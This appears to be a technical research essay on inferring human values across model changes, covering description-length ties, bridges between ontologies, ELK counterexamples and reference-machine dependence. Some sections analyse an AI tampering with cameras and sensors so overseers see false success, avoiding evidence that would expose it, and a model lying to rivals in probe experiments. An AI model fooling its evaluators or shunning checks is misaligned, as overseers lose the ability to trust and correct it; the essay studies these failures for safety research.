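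Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Applying F₁ to the simplest compatible pair gives (p_π, 0) and, by the definition of c-reasonable, adds at most c bits. F₂ and F₃ produce the other two degenerate pairs with the same bound. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,100.

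Proposition 8 concerns the reasonable pair itself. If (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour, so is (−p, −R), because the two changes of sign cancel. F₄ converts each pair into the other, so their description lengths differ by at most c bits. Describing someone as wanting to be healthy and pursuing health with ordinary human lapses therefore takes nearly the same number of bits as describing the same person as wanting to be ill and being very bad at pursuing illness.

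An appendix to the paper gives a more natural example of opposite rewards behind the same act. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. For this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other. We could tell the two explanations apart from the algorithm in Alice's head if we knew what its variables stood for.

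A penalty on running time doesn't restore the reasonable answer. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the first degenerate pair stays close to the minimum when the measure includes time. The other two pairs also stay close if the planner can inspect the reward function's code. Banning the three pairs by name isn't enough either. Armstrong has said that two bits would exclude them, but that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. Excluding those too would mean adding information until one had more or less written in the correct pair by hand.

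### Is the reasonable pair really more complex?

Propositions 7 and 8 show that the degenerate pairs have close to the minimum complexity. The reasonable pair could too, so the propositions don't establish that the simplest pair is bad. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is well above the minimum, and they offer three informal arguments for this.

The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so choosing one set of judgements requires information that the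 policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to read preferences from behaviour without finding one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied in 2019 that these arguments prove too much, because they would also show that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists, too, explain the history of the universe with a pair, a set of laws and an initial condition. A degenerate pair, with an empty void as the initial condition and a law that says the whole of history then happens, is almost as short as the simplest pair. The actual laws are also complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

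He then stated the opposite hypothesis, that the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. This is consistent with both propositions. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and the shortest program for the policy might run the reasonable planner on the reasonable reward. The degenerate pairs would then include the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it. The reasonable pair is very complex, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the policy is also very complex and only the difference matters.

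Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to knowing the person's policy. In his view, splitting the policy into planner and reward is a further step that adds nothing to the predictions. He develops this view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to better predict behavior. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the split between laws and initial conditions, to answer questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Under the degenerate law, for example, posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

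The comparison with physics is helpful up to a point, but the split between planner and reward matters especially for an agent that serves people's preferences. The agent discards the planner and maximises the reward, so two planner-reward pairs that predict exactly the same behaviour can lead it to do opposite things.

Armstrong's best argument for the conjecture is that the reasonable pair determines the person's biases, meaning how far their behaviour falls short of the ideal in every state. That is a lot of intricate information, whereas the degenerate pairs give trivial answers, such as no shortfall anywhere. So the reasonable pair must be longer than the policy, unless there is a short way to compute the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the reasonable planner and reward,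 computing the biases takes almost no extra code. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but thought that somebody would have to support it, and that the failure so far to find such a method was evidence against it.

Kokotajlo is right that nobody has established the conjecture, and Armstrong agreed that it has much weaker formal support than the propositions. But Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity does fail to reveal preferences, partly because the shortest description of a human mind probably doesn't divide into a planner and a reward, so he didn't defend his own hypothesis as true.

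### What a change of language can reverse

Suppose Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true in a c-reasonable language L, and the reasonable pair takes m bits, fewer than any other. By Proposition 7, its lead over each degenerate pair is at most c bits. A small change of language is then enough to reverse the order. Let L′ treat programs as follows:

- If a program begins with 0, L′ runs the rest as L would and applies F₁ to the result if it is a planner-reward pair.
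- If a program begins with 10, L′ runs the rest as L would and leaves the result alone.

The reasonable pair now takes m + 2 bits, and the indifferent planner with zero reward takes m + 1. No description is more than two bits longer on L′ than on L, and L′ is still at least (c + 1)-reasonable. L′ is contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's criterion barely distinguishes it from L. So on Kokotajlo's hypothesis, the reasonable pair and its degenerate rivals are nearly tied.

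If the conjecture is true instead and the gap is larger than c, the degenerate pairs beat the reasonable one in every language that meets the criterion, so choosing among those languages would not prevent the reasonable pair from being rejected.

In either case, the two signs of the reward remain nearly tied. A language that changes the sign of both parts of any planner-reward pair before printing it swaps the description lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R), just as a machine that reverses matrices swaps the two corridor bridges. Such a language isn't especially strange, since engineers often describe a controller by the costs it minimises instead of the rewards it maximises. A list of someone's costs, read as a list of rewards, gives the opposite of what that person wants.

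## Can later evidence still decide between bridges, and would an agent collect it?

Later evidence can decide between two bridges if they imply different observations, or different answers to a question that somebody can answer. But an agent that has already settled on a bridge may have no reason to look for such evidence. The choice has seemed one-shot so far, because what the agent sees after adopting a new model may have no bearing on φ. Thomas Colthurst questioned this premise in a short 2013 post about de Blanc's paper.

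Colthurst thought it made more sense to treat φ as given than to construct it. In his view, almost any evidence strong enough to make a robot replace its model also strongly suggests how the old and new models correspond. His example was special relativity, which limits relative velocities to the speed of light but also specifies how to combine the new velocities and how acceleration changes them.

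### What the evidence for a new model reveals

Temperature fits Colthurst's view well. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers someone who cares about heat and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. This person has lost nothing, because the vibrating particles are the heat. In a gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's movement is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Without this bridge, we couldn't use the molecular theory to predict thermometer readings, so the evidence for the theory is also evidence for the bridge.

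Observations can even correct a bridge that is slightly too simple. Suppose a rival bridge counts all kinetic energy as heat, including that of the gas moving as a whole. The rival is arguably shorter because it doesn't subtract the common motion, and it agrees with the correct bridge about any gas at rest. But on a train moving at 100 metres per second, the rival predicts a nitrogen temperature about 11 degrees higher than the correct bridge does. With a thermometer whose typical error is one degree, a single reading provides about 90 bits of evidence against the rival.

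Colthurst's own example is less clear. In the old physics, velocity was distance divided by time, and you could add velocities along a line. In relativity, no single quantity does both. Two velocities of 0.6 times the speed of light combine to 0.88 times the speed of light, not 1.2. Another quantity, rapidity, adds in the old way and has no upper limit. At one percent of the speed of light, velocity and rapidity differ by about one part in 30,000.

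Suppose a robot's goal, set under the old physics, was to travel at 1.2 times the speed of light. If old velocity corresponds to new velocity, the goal is impossible. If it corresponds to rapidity, the robot should travel at 0.83 times the speed of light. The evidence for relativity shows exactly how velocity and rapidity are related, but not which one the robot's goal was about.

Sometimes the old concept has no clear successor. Christiano imagined asking whether Alice is sick when she has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. It isn't clear that a bridge should round this to "sick" or "not sick", and he thought an AI would do better to explain the complication. More medical tests would give us a better description of the bacteria, but they wouldn't settle whether to call Alice sick.

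Colthurst saw a related gap. Suppose a robot is averse to taking risks with one resource and then discovers a second. It may learn whether the two are interchangeable, which is relevant, but otherwise it won't become cautious about the second unless its designers have also specified how its values should extend to new things.

His larger complaint was that even a correct φ may not give the right values. If a line of ten positions turns out to have a hundred, and φ rounds each new position down to an old one, a robot that wanted to reach the far end becomes indifferent among the last ten positions. As one reader replied, de Blanc's φ can be probabilistic and so can smooth out the steps, but discovering the finer positions doesn't determine how to smooth them. Colthurst proposed a prior over utility functions, but one of his criteria was that short, fast programs should compute the function,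 and which programs are short and fast depends on the reference machine.

Colthurst is right about cases like temperature, where the new theory needs the bridge to explain observations that the old theory already explained. His argument is much weaker when the new theory explains everything without the bridge.

### Better sensors

An agent can also run new experiments after adopting the model. These help if the bridges lead to different forecasts, as on the train, but they can't distinguish the two mirror-image corridor bridges. Christiano's case is harder. In it, an indirect map gives what a person would conclude from a video, while the intended map gives what is in the room.

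Christiano suggested improving the observations. The indirect map has to include the process that produces the observations, so if that process becomes hard enough to describe or compute, the intended map could become simpler. He thought the most realistic way to do this was to have AI helpers design increasingly ingenious sensors.

Suppose we add a scale to the room with the cat and keep the person's prior as before. If the camera shows a cat and the scale shows no weight, a person would suspect the camera, so the indirect map now reports a fake. But if one camera hacker in a thousand also rigs the scale, the indirect map gives the cat a probability of 99.9997 percent when both sensors indicate a cat, up from 99.7 percent with the camera alone.

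The scale has therefore improved the indirect map without ruling it out. The two maps now give the same answer for the simple hack, but in the rarer scene that fools both sensors, the indirect map gives the wrong answer with even more confidence.

Christiano had doubts. People would have to rely on the helpers to explain an exotic sensor's readings, which is the original problem again. Even a very capable helper might also be able to do little more than build smaller cameras. He guessed that either nobody can fool the sensors at all, or the intended map gains only "a modest constant edge". A constant edge doesn't help much here, because changing the reference machine can also shift the comparison by a constant number of bits.

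Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) works through several more ways to use sensors:

- **Hidden sensors.** People could install sensors that the AI never has to predict, and look at their readings before they label a scene. But the AI may find these sensors or guess where people put them, and the indirect map can then include them.
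- **Hypothetical sensors.** An AI could learn to predict a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, and people could then ask about sensors they never built. Since its training covered only real sensors, it may treat a description of a missing one as a sign that something is wrong with the data.
- **Experiments after the fact.** Another AI might help people build an X-ray machine to check whether a diamond is really in its vault. This fails if the tampering extends to the new instrument, or if the "experiment" does some tampering of its own and so makes an honest room look suspicious.

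Identifying tampering by how few steps it takes to expose would make the most thorough tampering look the safest. The post describes a case where, if an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, the tampering can be exposed in N steps. A 200-step job then takes 10 steps to expose, but a 3,100-step job takes 300, which is longer than it would take to tamper with an untouched room and then expose that tampering.

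The post claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In ordinary life, an extra camera often catches the thief. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a more basic limit. A predictor's internal model may not distinguish real smiling people from tampered sensors. If it doesn't, no bridge from that model could give the two cases different values.

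### Asking the people whose values they are

People's judgements can settle questions that no sensor can. Suppose the corridor agent's designers say whether the new middle square counts as old square 2 or old square 3, and they give the answer they intend 95 percent of the time. One answer then shifts the odds by a factor of 19, or about 4.2 bits, which is more than the three-bit advantage that one of the mirror-image bridges might have on a particular machine.

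Labels on many different cases can overcome much larger advantages. At the same error rate, each label on a case where two bridges disagree provides 3.8 bits of evidence on average. About eleven labels overturn a 40-bit lead, and about 115 overturn the 440-bit lead that an unfavourable machine might create. If the bridges disagree on enough cases that people can judge, the choice of machine washes out quickly.

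A label helps decide between bridges only where they disagree, and the indirect map agrees with people wherever they judge from the observations it uses. A label can expose that map only if the labeler knows more than those observations show, perhaps because she hacked the camera herself. But an indirect map that also uses her extra knowledge would fit her labels too.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes. If the mistakes are regular enough to learn and occur during training, every agent that performs optimally under all changes in the environment simulates the evaluator. Their proofs assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so the problem arises even when nobody needs a bridge.

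In its account of the prize results, the Alignment Research Center discusses two ways to get labels for cases that people can't judge. One is to train in simulations whose builders know the true answer. The objection is that realistic enough simulations are extremely hard to build, and that a translator that is honest in a simulation may not be in the real world.

The other is to train the system on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's quality would discourage this. But then a request for a perfect evaluator's judgement would be unlike anything in the training data, and the system's answer could be strange.

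### Experiments with labels

Recent experiments on language models test parts of this argument. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The experiment then tests whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, can recover the bit.

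In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer prescribed by the game are always the same, so labels from those conversations can't show which of the two the probe has found. In conversations with rivals, the bit and the answer are always opposite, so a probe that has found the prescribed answer will rank the cases in reverse.

Jayabahu found nearly this in a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. The measure was the probability that a probe scores a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. Probes trained only on conversations with allies got 0.006 on rivals, while probes also trained on labelled rival conversations got 1.000. The second group had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt states the bit, they may just have found a copy of it. The result still fits the argument well, since the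 labels helped where the candidate answers differ.

Jayabahu also found a near tie between bridges. Under one prompt, two probes of Llama-3.1-8B both had perfect accuracy on allies that neither was trained on, but on the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The labels don't settle much beyond cases like the labelled ones. Jayabahu took probes trained on both allies and rivals and tested them on a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The score fell as low as 0.282. People monitoring a model they haven't yet caught lying may also have no labelled lies to use.

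In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for cases where people can't label the hard examples. Some methods use no labels, and others learn from easy labelled examples, such as which of two numbers is larger. In one test, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. No method was reliable across all the tests.

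Canavan and colleagues suspect that the methods pick whichever feature is most salient to the model. If so, salience determines the choice when the labels don't, much as description length does for bridges. The most salient feature may also vary between models, as the shortest description varies between machines.

Some values are impossible to guess without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method without labels fails to find one person's arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the poems reveals it. But labels from people can be inaccurate. On a task where the model is much better than people, the annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate, while the method without labels reached 80 percent.

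Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of extrapolating to better evaluators in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A model checked users' answers to simple sums, and its reward depended partly on agreeing with the user. Each training example stated how much the evaluator favoured agreement. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator gave no credit for agreement, a setting it had never trained on. It then accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without those statements.

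This result is better than the Alignment Research Center's objection might lead us to expect, but the test was fairly mild. In half the range of settings used in training, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it, so the model only had to continue a pattern. How the model generalised also depended on the random seed. Of the nine runs in the average, which differed only in their seed, six learned to follow the label and three did not.

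### Learning from earlier changes of model

An agent that has replaced its model before can use the record of how people judged the earlier bridges. Suppose the corridor once grew from two squares to three, and the designers said that the new middle square counted as the left one. That judgement favours a bridge that maps the middle square of the five-square corridor to the left one as well. It breaks a tie that observations cannot, but only if the designers would treat the two changes the same way.

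The Alignment Research Center discusses a more systematic version in its prize results. People train translators for a series of gradually better predictors, instead of one translator for a very complex predictor, and penalise each change from one translator to the next. For the first predictor, honest translation may be the simplest option. After that, slightly updating an honest translator may always incur a smaller penalty than switching to one that simulates a human.

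This could work well while the models change gradually. It could fail if a predictor starts to model the world in a completely different way, as when someone who tracked every cell in the Game of Life begins to track moving shapes instead. Even if the new method has little influence at first, an honest translator needs a whole new section to cover it, and adding a human simulator for that part may take far fewer bits. The result could be a translator that is honest only about facts stored in the old way.

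The record is thus least useful for the most radical changes, which are the ones that cause ontological crises. For example, an agent can't infer from the fact that heat is molecular motion whether velocity in Newtonian mechanics corresponds to velocity or to rapidity in special relativity.

### A prior that discourages looking

Where evidence could decide between bridges, the agent still has to collect it. AIXI explores too little to correct a biased prior, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs a prior under which AIXI may never explore.

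Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. Take any computable policy π, such as "always turn left", and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Since ξ′ includes ξ, it still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior too.

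ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π. The likelihoods cancel, as they do for two bridges that share a world model, so ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent confident in ν forever.

That is enough to stop the agent from exploring. Departing from π gives a reward of 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if it isn't, so the expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will keep following it and earn an average reward of one third, although random guessing would earn one half.

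The machine needed for this need not be very exotic. With ε = 0.01, a machine that implements the dogmatic prior can run the original machine's programs with at most seven extra bits. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the original one takes more bits, because the program must describe π and ε, but these descriptions can be short. Seven extra bits can determine everything the agent does here, whereas in sequence prediction they would add at most about 4.9 nats of log-loss in total.

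AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it doesn't learn about policies it never follows. Exceptions include sequence prediction by an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the prospect of later penalties can't deter it.

### Does the agent have a reason to check its bridge?

A similar problem arises when an agent uses its chosen bridge to decide how much information is worth. Suppose the corridor agent wants to be on old square 2 and is standing on the new middle square. According to φ_L it is already there, but according to φ_R it has to step left, which lowers its utility by 0.2. Being on old square 2 is worth 1, and the agent can ask its designers, who always answer correctly.

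| The agent's view | Stay | Step left | Ask first, then act | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 in favour of φ_L (machine U) | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.978 | 0.089 |
| 4 to 1 in favour of φ_R (machine V) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Certain of φ_L | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent asks when its reference machine is U but not when it is V. The reference machine therefore affects both the initial ranking and whether the agent gets the answer that would make the ranking irrelevant. If φ_L has a 40-bit lead, the gain from asking is less than a trillionth, so almost any penalty will stop the agent from asking.

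In the last row, the agent has chosen φ_L and dropped φ_R. It then gains nothing from asking, and may even expect to lose. If it would obey an answer in favour of φ_R, it would give up 0.2 to leave a square that is correct under φ_L. An agent that uses the indirect map has a stronger incentive to avoid new evidence. It gets 0.997 from a hacked camera, and installing a new scale would reduce that to zero if people would take the scale's reading into account.

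The bridge problem closely parallels the dogmatic prior but is worse in one respect. AIXI could refute ν by departing from π once and receiving any reward above zero, whereas no action will distinguish two observationally equivalent bridges unless somebody can say which one is right.

An agent with a wrong bridge is also worse off than AIXI because AIXI may abandon a bad policy. If AIXI comes to expect less than ε from following π, it has little left to lose and may try something else. Its rewards come from outside, so they can show that π is going badly. An agent that calculates its own values through a wrong bridge may never notice a problem, because it would rate the hacked camera as a near-perfect success.

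The bridge problem is easier in another respect. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI expect disaster if it explores, while an agent that has settled on a bridge usually just sees no benefit in checking it. Evidence the agent receives without seeking it can still change its mind, if it has kept some probability on the other bridge. Designers can also require the agent to ask before acting on a new model, and asking needn't be dangerous.

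General remedies for too little exploration have more serious drawbacks. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to take extra exploratory actions. Its average performance converges to the best possible whatever machine it starts with. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because little reward is available there and the best possible performance is easy to achieve.

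*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls below a threshold. It defers less and less often. For ordinary dangers this seems much better than reckless exploration, but the agent defers only when it expects a bad outcome, so one that expects 0.997 from a hacked camera wouldn't defer.

It also doesn't help if the agent treats itself as part of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. They prove that, if the truth is among the agents' hypotheses, each agent's behaviour comes close to the best response to its own beliefs. An agent that is certain of φ_L and stays on the middle square already meets that standard.

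## Can a better machine, or averaging, remove the dependence?

No known way of choosing a reference machine, or of averaging over machines, removes the dependence. Averaging over bridges doesn't remove it either, but it makes the machine matter less when two bridges are nearly tied. These remedies are attractive because they don't require new evidence about the bridge, which an agent may be unable to get or unwilling to seek.

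The most direct remedy would be to find a reference machine whose choice can be justified. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists identifying "natural" machines as an open problem. The most ambitious attempt to identify one ended in a proof that the method fails.

### Machines that emulate one another

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts with an extreme pair of machines. Suppose a million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary machine, U_nice, the shortest program for s almost certainly has about a million bits. A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its input is 0. When its input begins with 1, it runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is also universal, but on random input it prints s with probability at least 1/2, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) for U_nice.

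U_bad needs one extra bit to emulate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to emulate U_bad, because its program has to contain s. Müller's idea was to use this asymmetry to weight the machines, giving little weight to those that are hard to emulate. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on any one machine.

To find the weights, he used a random walk. Start at any universal machine and feed it a random bit. Once it has read that bit, it treats the remaining input as some machine would treat its whole input, and the walk moves to that machine. (If one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that isn't universal, the walk takes the other.) A machine's weight would be the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run. The weights μ would have to satisfy

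μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U), summed over all universal machines V,

where P(V → U) is the probability that the walk moves from V to U in one step. Weights that satisfy this equation and sum to one form a stationary distribution.

Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof builds an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, …, in which Mᵢ reads a block of i bits. If the bits are all zeros, the walk returns to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The probability of moving on is therefore 1/2 from M₁, 3/4 from M₂, 7/8 from M₃ and so on. The product of these probabilities, about 0.289, is a lower bound on the chance that a walk that reaches M₁ never returns. Over time the walk moves through ever more machines, and the long-run share of its time spent on each one is zero.

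Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed machine whenever a chosen string, such as 11, appears in the input. Two random bits are both 1 a quarter of the time, so the walk keeps returning to the fixed machine, which has a weight of at least one quarter. But the weights still depend on which reset string and fixed machine someone chooses.

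Even in such a set, odd machines need not have low weights. Müller proves that a machine that can emulate another with k extra bits has at most 2^k times the other's weight. For U_bad and U_nice, k is 1, so if both belonged to the set, this bound would still allow U_bad twice the weight of U_nice.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If the output of every machine in a set is passed through any computable rule that exchanges strings one to one, such as flipping every bit, the altered machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did. If the original set has a stationary distribution, so does the altered one, with the same weights on corresponding machines, but the probabilities now belong to different strings. How the machines emulate one another therefore gives no reason to call either set the natural one.

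Müller compares this to renaming the things that the strings describe. A physicist can record the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two records may differ in complexity. He concludes that every attempt to remove the machine constant will run into this ambiguity and fail. He proved this only for his own method. His argument about other methods is informal, but it is hard to answer because a successful method would need a reason to prefer one naming to another.

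The argument applies to the corridor in which four squares become five. Bridge φ_L sends the new middle square to old square 2, and φ_R sends it to old square 3. The machine U′ is U with every matrix reversed before printing, so it is a renaming of U in exactly Müller's sense. If φ_L has odds of 8 to 1 on U, φ_R has the same odds on U′, and an average that weights the two machines equally gives the bridges even odds. Even odds are sensible for two mirror images, but they bring back the tie that description length was supposed to break.

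### A short compiler on an agreed machine

A more modest proposal is to exclude only the absurd machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. U_bad fails this test because its interpreter has to contain the million-bit string. They favour the assembly language of a simple processor as the standard. If someone invents a language in which the variable j stands for an enormous string, "print j" describes that string in a few characters, but the program becomes long when compiled into assembly.

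Rathmanner and Hutter admit that the proposal is circular, because the machine that everyone accepts should itself be the most natural one. They think a convention would be good enough, since lengths on intuitively natural machines should be roughly equal. Leike considers a stricter version that also requires a short interpreter for the accepted machine on the candidate. He objects that this only moves the choice to the accepted machine.

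His figures for two badly behaved machines show how much the stricter test would catch:

| Prior | What it does to an agent | Extra bits to run the bad machine on an ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | For m steps, every action looks equally good | Enough to describe m, plus a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | The agent keeps to a policy π while it expects more than ε from it | Enough to describe π and ε, plus a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

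The machine behind the indifference prior reads m bits before the program and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so the agent believes nothing it does in those steps affects what it will observe. When m is one million, a short interpreter can run this machine on an ordinary one, because "one million" is easy to describe, so the machine passes the original test. The machine fails the stricter test because every ordinary program needs a million extra bits to run on it. But the dogmatic machine with its seven-bit interpreter can pass both tests if its policy is simple.

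Suppose a short-compiler rule admits only machines whose description lengths for bridges stay within 20 bits of those on an agreed machine R. The machine constant for any two admitted machines is then at most 40 bits, so a bridge that leads by more than 80 bits on one of them leads on all of them.

This is better than having no limit, but a three-bit lead is still unsafe. Reducing the limit to zero would only leave the tie to be broken by an arbitrary feature of R's design, and the reversed machine R′ would have been an equally good standard. A convention is harmless when researchers only want comparable figures, as with the length of a metre. It is a poor basis for an agent's values, since the agent's preference between two squares would depend on the order in which a standards committee listed the columns of a matrix.

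### Adding what people already know

Rathmanner and Hutter's other remedy is to give the predictor background knowledge. This can either be placed before the observations, as if the predictor had seen it earlier, or supplied as extra input using conditional description lengths. They recommend the first method for data from similar experiments and the second for a partial theory. They argue that if the knowledge includes all of science, even a short experiment continues a very long sequence, so the choice of machine hardly affects the predictions.

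Science can be put in front of the observations as more data, or it can be supplied as input. Treating the two methods as nearly equivalent is reasonable for prediction, but they can affect the choice of bridge differently. If two bridges share a world model that accounts for all the data, adding science to the data leaves odds of 8 to 1 between them unchanged. The exception is sentences in which people say how the old and new states correspond, if the agent treats them as answers about the bridge. Supplying science as input can change the odds because it changes the description lengths.

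The knowledge shortens the intended bridge only if it contains the correspondence that the bridge needs. Temperature is a favourable case because physics textbooks state that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' disordered motion. In a library of a billion sentences, a program can point to the right one with a 30-bit number and copy the rule instead of spelling it out.

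Christiano's cat is a harder case. The intended map has to pick out the arrangements of small parts that count as a cat in the room. A library describes cats in terms of fur, bones and cells, so it may supply much of the intended map if the agent's new model uses those terms or the standard terms of physics. But if the agent has learned its own variables from raw data, no textbook explains which of them correspond to fur. Rathmanner and Hutter note that extra input unrelated to an object leaves its description length essentially the same.

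The knowledge can also shorten the wrong bridge, since a library that covers human perception well might help the indirect map too. Extra input never makes a description longer, because the program can ignore it. Suppose the intended map takes 100,000 bits and the indirect map takes 300. Even if the library shortens only the intended map, and by 90 percent, that map still takes 10,000 bits, far more than the indirect map.

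A larger library does not reduce the machine constant, because the constant also applies to conditional lengths. The library also contains no evidence for choosing between φ_L and φ_R, so even a complete account of modern science would not settle which one to use for the middle square of the corridor.

### Averaging over machines

An agent could give some weight to every machine instead of choosing one. Young studies this for sequence prediction. His predictor has a prior over machines, called a hyperprior, and its forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts from each machine's universal prior.

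A universal mixture is a weighted average that gives every computable process a positive weight. (Strictly, it includes every process whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and a program must be able to approximate the weights from below too.) Young's main theorem shows that the set of averages of universal mixtures, with positive weight on every mixture, is exactly the set of universal mixtures, so averaging adds no new priors and rules out no old ones.

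Every average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture. Each mixture in the average already gives every process a positive weight, so we can multiply those weights by the mixture's own weight in the average. Adding the results for each process gives a single mixture in which every process has a positive weight.

The other half starts from an arbitrary universal mixture ξ and shows that it equals some average of mixtures. Let c be any average of all the universal mixtures. By the first half, c is a universal mixture too, so it appears somewhere in ξ's own list of components. Take a small amount δ of the weight that ξ gives to c, and rescale what is left of ξ so that it makes up the remaining 1 − δ of the total. Call the rescaled mixture ξ′. Then

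ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc.

ξ′ is a universal mixture, and c spreads its share δ over all the others. So ξ, which could have been any universal mixture, is an average over all of them.

The second half of the theorem implies that some set of positive weights over all the mixtures exactly reproduces any prior from a strange machine, such as the dogmatic prior. Averaging therefore doesn't protect against a bad prior unless there is a reason to prefer some weights to others. Young states that his predictor depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. A further prior over hyperpriors wouldn't help, because by the same theorem the result would again be a universal mixture.

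If the agent averages over two machines, U and V, it no longer has to choose between them, but it has to choose their weights. Suppose φ_L has a probability of 0.889 on U (odds of 8 to 1 in its favour) and 0.2 on V (4 to 1 against). If U gets weight w and V gets the rest, the average is 0.2 + 0.689w, so φ_L is more likely than not only if w is above 0.435. The description lengths provide no basis for choosing w.

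Young's predictor lets the data set the weights. It learns from a collection of separate sequences, and a machine gains weight whenever it assigns them a higher probability than the other machines do. This works well for prediction, since the average excess error per sequence goes to zero as the collection grows. But U and U′ differ only in how they print matrices, so they assign the same probability to every observation, and the data never change the initial ratio of their weights.

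Data can change the ratio between the weights of other machines, and this may be misleading. Suppose U and V start with equal weights, which gives φ_L a probability of 54 percent, and the observations are 100 times as probable on U as on V. The probability of φ_L rises to 88 percent, but only because U happened to combine better forecasts with shorter descriptions of φ_L. Another machine could have combined the same forecasts with shorter descriptions of φ_R.

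### Averaging over bridges

The agent could also stop selecting a single bridge. It could keep all the candidates, weight each by its probability, and rate an action by its average value across them:

value of an action = Σ P(φ) · (its value under φ), summed over the bridges φ.

Suppose there are two bridges, φ₁ and φ₂, and three actions. The first action is worth 1 under φ₁ and 0 under φ₂, and the second is the reverse. The third is a compromise, worth 0.7 under both. The table compares two pairs of machines, one in which the bridges' lengths differ by three bits and one in which they differ by one bit.

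| Odds on the agent's machine | First action | Second action | Compromise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 for φ₁ | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.7 | First action |
| 8 to 1 for φ₂ | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0.7 | Second action |
| 2 to 1 for φ₁ | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.7 | Compromise |
| 2 to 1 for φ₂ | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.7 | Compromise |

A change of machine still reverses the agent's behaviour at 8 to 1 but doesn't affect it at 2 to 1, although the machines still disagree about which bridge is more probable. An agent that selected the shorter bridge and discarded the other would take the first or the second action in all four rows, and would get nothing if that bridge was wrong.

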